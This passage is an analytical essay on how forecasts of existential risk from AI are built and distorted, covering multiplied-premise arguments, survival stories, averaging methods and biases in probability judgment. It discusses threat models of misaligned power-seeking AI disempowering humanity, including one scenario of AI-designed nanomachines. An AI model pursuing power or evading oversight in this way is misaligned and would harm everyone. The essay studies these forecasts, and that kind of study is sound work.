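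Another error is treating an optional stage as required. Carlsmith concedes that his 5% is a lower bound for this reason. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of the three APS properties might still seek power. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases.

The size of this correction depends on what share of catastrophes from misaligned power-seeking would happen without all six premises being true. If one in five would, the total risk is 5.1% divided by 0.8, or 6.4%. If half would, it is about 10%. The correction alone would raise the estimate from 5% to 50% only if nine in ten would. Carlsmith would reject that, since he says he would be a lot less worried if he learned that any of the premises was false.

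The remaining error is a reluctance to give extreme numbers. Suppose ten things must happen and each has a 99% chance. The overall chance is about 90%. Someone who says 90% each time because 99% sounds arrogant will end up with about 35%. Each small error lowers the estimate, so the total error grows with the number of stages.

Harms argues that the 2.6% estimate in *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, contains all three errors. The essay gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, and a 30% chance that better methods fail too. It then gives a 40% chance that nobody catches the danger in time and shuts the systems down, and an 80% chance that the AI could defeat us.

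The blogger had anticipated the charge and replied that he was explicitly supposing the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. Harms answers that saying you are conditioning on a stage doesn't mean you have done it. The essay's second and third figures illustrate Harms's worry. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than we thought, yet the essay gives better methods the same 70% chance of success. Cutting that to 40% would double the total risk estimate, to 5.2%. But the later methods are meant to be more sophisticated, so equal figures don't necessarily mean the blogger failed to update.

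Harms also shows that multiplying a chain of conditions can exaggerate the danger when the conditions are for survival. Suppose humanity must survive each of the next hundred years, and 99% seems a modest estimate of its chance in any given year. Its chance of surviving all hundred is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which makes doom about 63% likely.

### When one failure is enough

Carlsmith also offers a shorter version of his argument with three premises: that people can build APS systems by 2070, that safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, and that the dangerous ones disempower humanity. He gives them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gives the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspects even this is too low, partly because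 he may have fallen for the multiple-stage fallacy himself.

A chain of conditions therefore doesn't force a low answer. Soares and Carlsmith differ mainly about what happens once the technology arrives, and changing the form of the argument wouldn't settle that. Their difference over when it will arrive matters less, since putting Soares's 85% into Carlsmith's calculation would raise the result only to 6%. Soares thinks that a sufficiently capable AI could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. He also expects this ability to arrive abruptly, because understanding 90% of such a design would not give an AI 90% of its power. Carlsmith doubts that technology typically works this way, since the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and later ones gradually flew further. If dangerous abilities also come gradually, people will have more chances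 to notice and respond.

Soares still prefers a different form. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as needing all of six conditions, whereas Soares treats any one of several conditions as enough. Suppose AI goes well only if people succeed at four tasks, and each has an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of succeeding at all four is 41%, so the risk of disaster is 59%. In this form, a reluctance to give extreme numbers makes the risk look too large. If the true chance of success at each task were 98%, the risk would be only 8%.

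Real disasters may fit neither form, since one might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. A model that allows for only one of these patterns will misestimate the risk from the other.

*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith asks whether humanity will avoid catastrophe, rather than whether it will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks Carlsmith's question leads people to give lower risk estimates, because avoiding catastrophe sounds like carrying on as usual, while reaching safety sounds like an achievement. But humanity could fail to reach safety by 2070, and so remain in danger, without suffering a catastrophe by then. The world has lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, for example, and has avoided nuclear war without making it extremely unlikely.

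A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% estimate means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". The objection is strong if we should expect disaster unless something prevents it. Carlsmith has some sympathy with the opposite view. His scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks most detailed visions of the future turn out wrong. Being 95% confident that a detailed prediction will fail doesn't usually seem excessive.

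### What multiplication gets right

Carlsmith uses a theorem of probability. The chance that A, B and C all happen equals the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given A and B. If the inputs are right, the product is right, however many stages there are. The fallacy is to use bad inputs, or to treat the product as the chance of something broader than A, B and C together.

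Leaving a claim whole can also mislead people. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith defends his method on the ground that an undivided claim can hide how many things have to be true. Someone who simply feels that the risk by 2070 is 30%, and who accepts Carlsmith's first two figures and his claim that the six premises cover nearly every case, must give the remaining four premises a combined chance of about 58%, or an average of 87% each. That may be right, but many people who say 30% will not have realised that they were committed to it.

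Carlsmith adds that a bias in one method of estimation doesn't show that another method is better. As a precaution, he rewrote the argument with fewer premises, and then in positive terms, as a series of ways things could turn out fine. All the versions imply a risk of about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't distort his estimate, because he deliberately made the answers agree and admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

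### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead examines how humanity could survive. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. The paper describes four ways this could happen, called survival stories.

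- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: people stop it, for example with a ban.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful but its goals do not lead it to destroy us.
- Oversight: some systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The estimated risk is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through the fourth.

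| Chance that each story fails, if the earlier ones have | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 96% |

Assigning each story a 50% chance of coming true gives a risk estimate close to Carlsmith's, while assigning each a 10% chance puts the risk of destruction above 50%.

The two kinds of total are not directly comparable. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while the survival stories have to hold for the next few thousand years, as Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment*. "Destroyed" also includes partial extinction and serious threats to people's autonomy.

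The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh observes that people debating AI risk normally assume we will survive and ask what could destroy us. In the reversed framing, the forecaster assumes destruction and asks what could prevent it, so anyone confident that we will survive has to say which survival story they are relying on and why it will not fail.

However, it does not fix every error in the multiple-stage fallacy. The probability of destruction is still the product of several figures, so a forecaster who is reluctant to say 95% and says 70% instead will still get too low a risk. Forecasters may also still fail to update. In the earlier example with four safeguards, judging each on its own gave 6% when the answer was 33%, and the same would happen with four survival stories whose failures had a common cause.

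But the effect of leaving something out does change. Leonard Dung, another philosopher, argues that the method will overestimate the risk if it leaves out a fifth way to survive. If each of the four stories is 90% likely to fail, adding a fifth with a 30% chance of coming true would reduce the estimated risk from 66% to 46%.

Dung suggests that humanity might survive even if many superhuman AI systems had hostile goals and were beyond human control, because the others might stop any one of them from taking over. Similarly, he argues, no human has yet destroyed humanity because no individual has the power and large groups that wanted to would find it hard to work together. Cappelen and his co-authors count such cases as oversight, but Dung replies that the label matters less than whether forecasters considered these cases when estimating the chance that oversight fails. A forecaster who pictured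 only human inspectors switching off rogue AI systems would have left these cases out.

Such a standoff would also have to last. If it had a one in a thousand chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 63% chance of breaking down within a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point in reply to Svarc, who defends the alignment story. They doubt that people could deter vastly more powerful AI systems, and add that over thousands of years even nation states pose a serious risk of causing extinction.

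Dung thinks that completing the list with "any other way to survive" doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the chance of a category without some idea of what is in it. The same problem affects an entry for unlisted pathways to extinction. His solution is to use both methods. Arguments like Carlsmith's may miss ways to be destroyed and so give a lower bound on the risk, while survival stories may miss ways to survive and so give an upper bound. The actual risk should lie between the two, and if the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

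This is a useful check if both estimates cover the same outcome and period. But the bounds account only for omissions. Someone who gives each survival story a 50% chance gets an "upper bound" of 6%, and if those chances are too high, the real risk could be far higher.

Vredenburgh also gives a reason to doubt that survival stories yield an upper bound. The method assumes that one success is enough, so that if AI stops improving, for example, humanity is safe. This assumption holds for a sudden attack by a superintelligence but not for Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, since a technical plateau would leave in place the AI systems that were gradually weakening society. The method would then underestimate the risk, whereas Dung argues that it overestimates it. Both could be right, since they point to different omissions.

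She thinks accumulative risk also makes a cultural plateau less likely. Cappelen and his co-authors expect an accident to lead to a ban more readily than careful reflection would. But a weakening system may show few signs of trouble until it is close to collapse. Before the financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from one another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. Reflection may not be much more likely to lead to a ban, since each release of a slightly more advanced AI system adds very little risk, and a regulator who considers releases one at a time may never find one worth stopping.

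### Averaging over uncertain stages

Everyone who uses these models is unsure of the inputs. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. A health economist entered an essay claiming that treating this uncertainty properly lowers the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI to 1.6%. The method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to "dissolve" the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when there seem to be so many places they could live.

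The economist asked 42 readers of online forums interested in AI risk for their probabilities at each stage of a model based on Carlsmith's, assuming AGI is invented. Averaging the answers at each stage and multiplying the averages gave 18.7%. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each stage, and multiplied the chosen answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. More than half of the products were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Low results were common because one very low answer makes the whole product low, even if every other answer is 100%.

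The economist reduced the 5,000 products to one number by taking the geometric mean of the odds. This involves turning each probability into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability. Both this choice of average and the decision to mix answers from different people matter a great deal.

| | Each respondent's own answers multiplied | Answers mixed between respondents |
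|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Most of the fall to 1.6% comes from the choice of average, which commenters on the essay objected to. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you board a bus with a one in a thousand chance of crashing or a bus with a one in two chance. Your chance of being in a crash is the simple average, about 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3%, and an insurer who set prices on that basis would lose money. The simple average is also correct for the essay's products, because the essay describes them as the risks in different worlds that we might be living in. There are good arguments for using the geometric mean to combine several experts' considered forecasts of the same event. The economist defended the geometric mean only weakly, and answered that any single average was less important than the spread.

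The mixing also lowers the result. If a pessimist gives each of four stages 90% and an optimist gives each 10%, their totals average 33%. When a computer repeatedly mixes their answers across stages, the average falls to 6%. This treats a person's view of one stage as unrelated to their view of the next, when both probably reflect a general opinion about how dangerous AI is. The survey answers were less strongly linked than in this example, and the economist judged the effect too small to overturn the conclusion. Still, the simple average is 17.3% without mixing and 9.6% with it.

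A third objection was that a few extreme answers might explain the result, perhaps from people who had not thought hard about the question. When the economist removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers at each stage, the geometric mean rose to around 7%. Other commenters pointed out that every calculation used Carlsmith's conjunctive structure, and that a disjunctive model would probably have given a much higher figure. The economist agreed that uncertainty about the structure needed its own analysis.

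These objections weaken the essay's 1.6% estimate more than its point about the spread. An average risk of 10% might mean that everyone is fairly sure of 10%, or that the risk is either negligible or enormous and we don't know which. In the second case, finding out is worth a lot of effort. In the survey, the stage at which people try to contain a misbehaving AI contributed more than any other stage to the difference between low and high totals. The 14 self-described experts put the chance of failure there at about three in four, while the other respondents put it at roughly one in two.

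## How much do lists, wording and number formats change the stated probability?

People have to supply the numbers for all of these models. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that the probabilities people state depend on which causes a question lists, how it describes the event and what form the answer takes. Most of their experiments concern everyday matters such as cars, illnesses and travel plans, so any claim that the results apply to AGI is a prediction.

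### Causes left off the list

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) gave college students a diagram of reasons a car might not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine faults, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Two other groups did the same with a diagram that lacked three of the named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

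*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that when branches were left out of a fault tree, students moved only a little of the missing branches' share to "all other problems". They would have moved all of it if they had noticed the gap. Car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same mistake.

| Group | Missing branches | Share "all other" needed | Share it got |
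|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | – | 7.8% |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine faults | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 13 mechanics | None | – | 6.0% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. With the same branches missing, the students moved about a sixth of the missing share to "all other problems" and the mechanics about two-fifths, although with so few mechanics the difference could be chance. The missing share was estimated from the answers of people who saw the full diagram, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that the answers were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth.

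These people were dividing up failures that had already happened, so their answers don't show whether a shorter list makes failure itself seem rarer. In a second study that tested this, people who saw a shortened diagram judged a failure to start, from any cause, to be less likely. This result matters most for AGI because it predicts that a forecaster who reads RAND's three routes to extinction, followed by "or anything else", will assign too little probability to the last entry and reach a lower total than someone who reads a longer list.

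Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the mistake. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may stretch the remaining branches to cover them (ambiguity), as a forecaster might count a laboratory accident under "engineered pathogens". Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). The remedy depends on the explanation, since a reminder helps people who have forgotten something, but people who trust the list too much need to know how its author chose the entries.

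In the 1978 experiments, people also gave a branch more weight when the diagram split it in two. Adding detail throughout the diagram had only small effects. An AI survey that listed "engineered viruses" and "engineered bacteria" separately would probably get a higher figure for biological attacks than one that listed "engineered pathogens".

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability that a hypothesis H is true, rather than an alternative A, is

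P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

where s, the support, is how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Replacing a general description with a list of specific forms, known as unpacking, can increase its support in two ways. It may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and it may make possibilities they already knew about more prominent.

If a forecaster gives extinction by AI a support of 1 and survival a support of 19, support theory puts the judged risk at 1/20, or 5%. A list of pathways that doubles the support for extinction raises the judged risk to 2/21, or about 9.5%. If a list of ways to survive doubles the support for survival instead, the judged risk falls to 1/39, or about 2.6%. The theory therefore predicts that people would be more optimistic if they read Cappelen and his colleagues' four survival stories before giving an overall estimate.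 The method can still yield a high risk when people multiply the chances that each story fails.

The choice of list also affects experts' estimates. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. These three and "none of the above" together received 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

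In another test, 52 doctors read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later but within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%.

Something similar could happen if specialists each estimated the risk from one AI pathway and somebody added up the answers. Each specialist would have one pathway vividly in mind and only a vague idea of the alternatives, so the total might be too high. It could also be too low if some pathways were left out. Judging pathways separately doesn't always inflate the total, though. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found conditions in which the answers for a complete set of outcomes add up to less than 100%.

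The distortion may disappear when there are only two outcomes. In a group of 149 medical students, half judged the chance that the heart patient would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If AI risk works the same way, the average chance of extinction given by some forecasters and the average chance of human survival given by others should also add up to about 100%. The estimate would then depend less on which outcome forecasters were asked about than on whether the question listed ways it could happen.

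Lists can also change people's decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and said that many diagnoses were possible. 20% of students recommended a brain scan when the description named only sinusitis as an example, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions. The longer list added no facts about the patient, but the students might reasonably have taken it as a hint from someone who knew more. A minister could take a list of AI pathways the same way, which would be sensible only if the list's author had good grounds for including those pathways.

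### Examples that lower the estimate

Experiments have found that unpacking an event into examples can make it seem less likely, contradicting the earlier support theory, which implies that this never happens. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001), 162 students judged how likely it was, for example, that Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. Without any examples, the average probability across such questions was 56.2%. Adding a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") made no real difference (57.3%), but adding an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets") lowered the average to 44.6%.

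Logically, the untypical example should not have changed the estimates, because "some types of pets" already included horses. It had an effect only when it was part of the question. Students who had instead memorised a list of words that included "horses" beforehand gave an average of 55.0%. By analogy, a far-fetched AI scenario may lower an estimate more when it appears in the survey question than when people have read about it a few minutes earlier.

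Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern, in which typical examples had no effect and untypical ones lowered judgements. They propose that people judge a general description by the typical cases that come to mind, and a description with examples mostly by those examples. An unusual example may therefore replace the cases people were already considering instead of adding to them. The estimate then falls if the example seems less likely than those cases, and rises if it seems more likely.

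Suppose that "AI causes human extinction" makes most people picture a superintelligence turning against its makers. They might then give a lower probability if the question includes "through the release of powerful greenhouse gases, or in some other way" than if it gives no example, because the gases seem an odd weapon for an AI. Yet extreme heating was the only route that the RAND team called a true extinction threat. An example that is well supported by evidence can therefore still make people underestimate the overall probability of extinction.

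The variety of the examples in a list also affects the stated probability. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, compared lists of similar examples with lists of varied ones in four experiments with 1,115 participants. One version of a question asked whether an Italian businessman would soon travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", while another named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Varied lists generally got higher probability estimates, by about five percentage points in each of two experiments with 131 and 494 people. The researchers suspected that a varied list brings more kinds of cases to mind, but a direct test did not support this explanation.

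A list of three sudden attacks, like the list of three cities in eastern Europe, consists of similar items. Replacing one attack with an accumulative collapse of the kind Kasirzadeh describes would make the list more varied, which might raise readers' estimate even if they thought the collapse no more likely than the attack it replaced.

These findings are easier to reconcile with the doctors' answers if a list's effect depends on whether it reminds people of something they would accept but had overlooked. In an earlier experiment, people gave a higher probability to "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to a trial not ending in a guilty verdict, perhaps because they had forgotten that juries can fail to agree. Few people would overlook horses in the same way. If so, a list of AI pathways should raise the estimates of people who find a plausible pathway they hadn't considered, and lower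 those of people who find only strange or weak examples. It may not change the estimate of a specialist who has already considered every pathway.

None of the experiments described so far asked about AI. A direct test would ask randomly chosen groups the same question about extinction from AI, show each group either no list, a list of familiar routes, a list of strange ones or a varied list, and compare their answers.

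### When a story seems likelier than the outcome

The chance that two things both happen can't be greater than the chance that either one does. People often break this rule, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The best-known example comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reports that when 142 people had to choose whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second.

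The same thing happens with questions about frequency. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, even though every word of the first kind is also of the second kind. Words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of. Training may have only a limited effect. Doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory still ranked two-part descriptions of people like Linda as more probable than the less likely part alone.

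In one story of extinction from AI, an AI company's system designs a virus, a cult releases it, and everyone dies. Somebody who hears only this story might give it a higher probability than somebody else gives to extinction from AI in general, even though it is only one way that could happen. Each extra step makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Detailed stories about how humanity would survive can likewise make survival seem too likely.

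A person who gives the story 5% and extinction in general 2% has to change at least one of the numbers, because the story is only one way extinction could happen. Either number could be wrong, since the story may have revealed a real danger or merely been vivid. Carlsmith's defence of splitting an argument into premises applies here, because multiplying the probabilities of the steps reminds people that all of them must happen.

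People may be less likely to rate a detailed event as more probable than one of its parts if they rate the parts first. In results that Busemeyer and colleagues review, the detailed event's average rating was more than ten percentage points above that of its less likely part in 7 of 24 conditions when people rated the detailed event first, and in 5 of 36 when they rated it last. Forecasters might therefore do better to estimate the overall risk before reading or rating any particular scenario, though they would then be estimating without whatever the scenarios could have taught them.

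### Could it all be random error?

The psychologists who discovered these patterns explained them through mental shortcuts, such as judging an event by how easily examples come to mind. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors. In their model, someone judges how common an event is by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with a small probability d. If the answer without errors would be P, the average answer is

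P + d − 2dP.

Random errors raise the average estimate of a rare event, because many cases without the event could be mistaken for cases with it, and few could be mistaken the other way round. If d, the chance of misreading a case, is 2%, an answer that would be 0.1% without errors becomes 2.1% on average, and one that would be 90% becomes 88.4%.

The model also predicts that a longer list of separately judged events will have a larger total. Suppose there are four AI pathways, no two of which can happen together, and each has an error-free probability of 1%. If d is 2%, people will put each pathway at about 3% on average, for a total of 11.8%, but they will put the chance that any of the four happens at 5.8%. The gap is three times d, and each further pathway widens it by 2 percentage points. When only two outcomes are possible, the errors cancel, which fits the medical students' total of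 99%.

To test their model, Costello and Watts combined people's answers in ways that should cancel the errors. For example, the chances of any two events should add up to the chance that both happen plus the chance that at least one happens. Individual answers were biased, but the combined answers were on average very close to what probability theory requires. That is hard to explain if people aren't following the theory at all.

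Random error probably doesn't explain all of these results. The formula depends on how likely an event is, not on how someone describes it, so by itself it doesn't explain why mentioning horses lowered the estimates about Sarah. Its simplest form, which assumes one error rate for every kind of event, also doesn't fit the 85% who got Linda wrong. If people's error-free answers obeyed the rule, random errors of equal size would reverse the order no more than about half the time.

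If the random-error account is right, sceptics of AGI risk have reason to distrust small positive estimates, because even someone with almost no grounds for worry would tend to report a few per cent. But if the error-free answer is above 50%, the same errors make the reported risk too low. Both sides therefore have reason to ask for the overall risk directly, as well as adding up the risks on a list.

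### The form of the answer

Asking for the same quantity in a different form can change the answer far more than most lists do. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which four groups judged how deadly various conditions are. One group estimated deaths per 100,000 people affected. Another received the total number affected and estimated how many had died. A third estimated how many people survive for each one who dies. The last received the number of deaths and estimated how many had survived. The researchers converted all the answers into deaths per 100,000.

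| Condition | Deaths per 100,000 | Number who died | Survivors per death | Number who survived | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 1 |
| Cancer | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 | 37,500 |
| Heart attacks | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |

For heart attacks, the highest typical answer was about 210 times the lowest. No format was most accurate for every cause of death. Asking for deaths per 100,000 produced the closest answer for heart attacks but one nearly 400 times too high for influenza. All four groups still judged heart attacks and cancer to be deadlier than influenza, so people's ranking of dangers may be more reliable than their numerical estimates.

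The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger difference in a survey of the public about human extinction, which accompanied its 2022 forecasting tournament. The median estimate of the risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds of the form "1 in X". With a world population of eight billion, the first estimate implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530.

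The two versions differed in answer format, and the odds version also included examples of very unlikely events. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers disagreed about which difference mattered more. One argued that people mostly see odds used for things like lotteries and percentages for things like elections, so the format alone would make them think of very different numbers. Another suspected that the examples mattered more, and proposed testing this by pairing percentages with rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and odds with common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

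Neither median is good evidence of what the public believes until someone tests the two changes separately. A person who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage, or "1 in a million" because it is a familiar phrase. If most people meant "extremely unlikely", a headline that the public sees a 5% risk of extinction would be too alarming. The lower figure could be just as misleading, since people who had just read about lightning deaths may have used them as a guide to what number to give.

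An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it had probably influenced the tournament's forecasters less, because most of the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) were used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still matter. If the switch to odds changed the public's answers nearly a millionfold, even a thousandfold change among superforecasters would transform their estimates.

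Asking for odds might produce smaller estimates, but reporting a given estimate as odds might make it more frightening to readers. The commenter who blamed the odds format also thought that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low, while a one in a thousand chance sounds high.

### What AI researchers and language models answer

Wording made a smaller difference among AI researchers. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed them using three versions of its question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", giving different versions to different respondents.

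| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% |

The second question covers fewer cases than the first, because AI advances could also destroy humanity through deliberate misuse. Its probability therefore can't be higher, yet the median answer was twice as high. This resembles the conjunction fallacy, and support theory would attribute the higher median to the question's mention of a specific cause. The two medians come from different people, so they don't show that any individual researcher was inconsistent.

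The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% also overstates how much the answers differed. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% differed by less than 14 percentage points between the versions, so at most about one in seven would have had to answer differently to produce the doubling. Many people choose round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median from one round number to the next. The time limit in the third version made no difference to the median, perhaps because most researchers were already thinking of the coming century or were not thinking about dates at all.

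Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the first of these questions to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026, asking each model five times at each of its reasoning settings. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 human researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

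More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text that models process) to 13.2% at $16. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates varied less. Extra reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the upper limit that models put on the risk.

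Agreement between 241 models is much weaker evidence than agreement between 241 independent experts. The models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include published answers to this question, and developers also train them in how to respond. In 18% of the answers, the explanation referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgement and plausibly reflects an average of what people have written. More expensive models may have given higher answers because they understand AI better, but the difference may equally come from their training.

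The study also cannot show how much the answer depends on how the question is asked, because Kauk used a single English prompt. It asked for a probability between 0 and 1, then listed four possible causes: malicious use, a competitive race, organisational failures and rogue AI. The researchers' version had no such list, so it is unclear how much of the gap between their median of 5% and the models' 10% comes from the list. The models chose rogue AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers at default settings, but they had to pick one of the four causes and had no equivalent of "all other problems".

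## When do reasons for doubt justify a low estimate?

Even when a question about AGI is carefully worded, forecasters have to decide how their doubts should affect their estimates. People use "doubt" to mean three different things, and only one of them justifies a lower estimate by itself.

### Evidence of safety, flawed arguments and ignorance

Suppose a neighbour tells you that your house will probably burn down this year because its wiring is faulty. You then learn one of the following:

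- An electrician has tested the wiring and found it in excellent condition. This is evidence of safety, and you should now think a fire less likely than you did before the neighbour spoke.
- The neighbour was looking at the plans of a different house. This is a flaw in an argument for danger. It takes you back to what you believed before, which was that your house had the ordinary risk of a fire.
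- Nobody has ever inspected the wiring. This is ignorance, and it gives you no reason to think the wiring is safe.

A reliable test showing that AI systems have the goals their developers intended would be evidence of safety. Showing that one of Carlsmith's six premises lacks support reveals a flaw in his argument, while saying that nobody knows what a superintelligence would want expresses ignorance.

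A test result that is twice as likely in a world where AI is safe as in one where it is deadly should halve the estimated odds of extinction. A forecaster who began at 20%, or odds of one to four, should move to one to eight, or about 11%. A result that is equally likely in both worlds should not change the estimate, even if it sounds reassuring.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation of risk gives the chance of disaster only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

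P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

This is the law of total probability. The first term covers the cases where the argument is sound, and the second covers those where it is flawed.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were flawed, making the overall risk just over one in a million. If the risk given a flaw were 1%, the overall risk would be about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the overall risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so refining the original calculation would hardly help.

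A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the top journals are, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The error may be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of four to eight. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

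The paper's main test case is particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. An influential analysis used similar cosmic-ray collisions in space to put the risk at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

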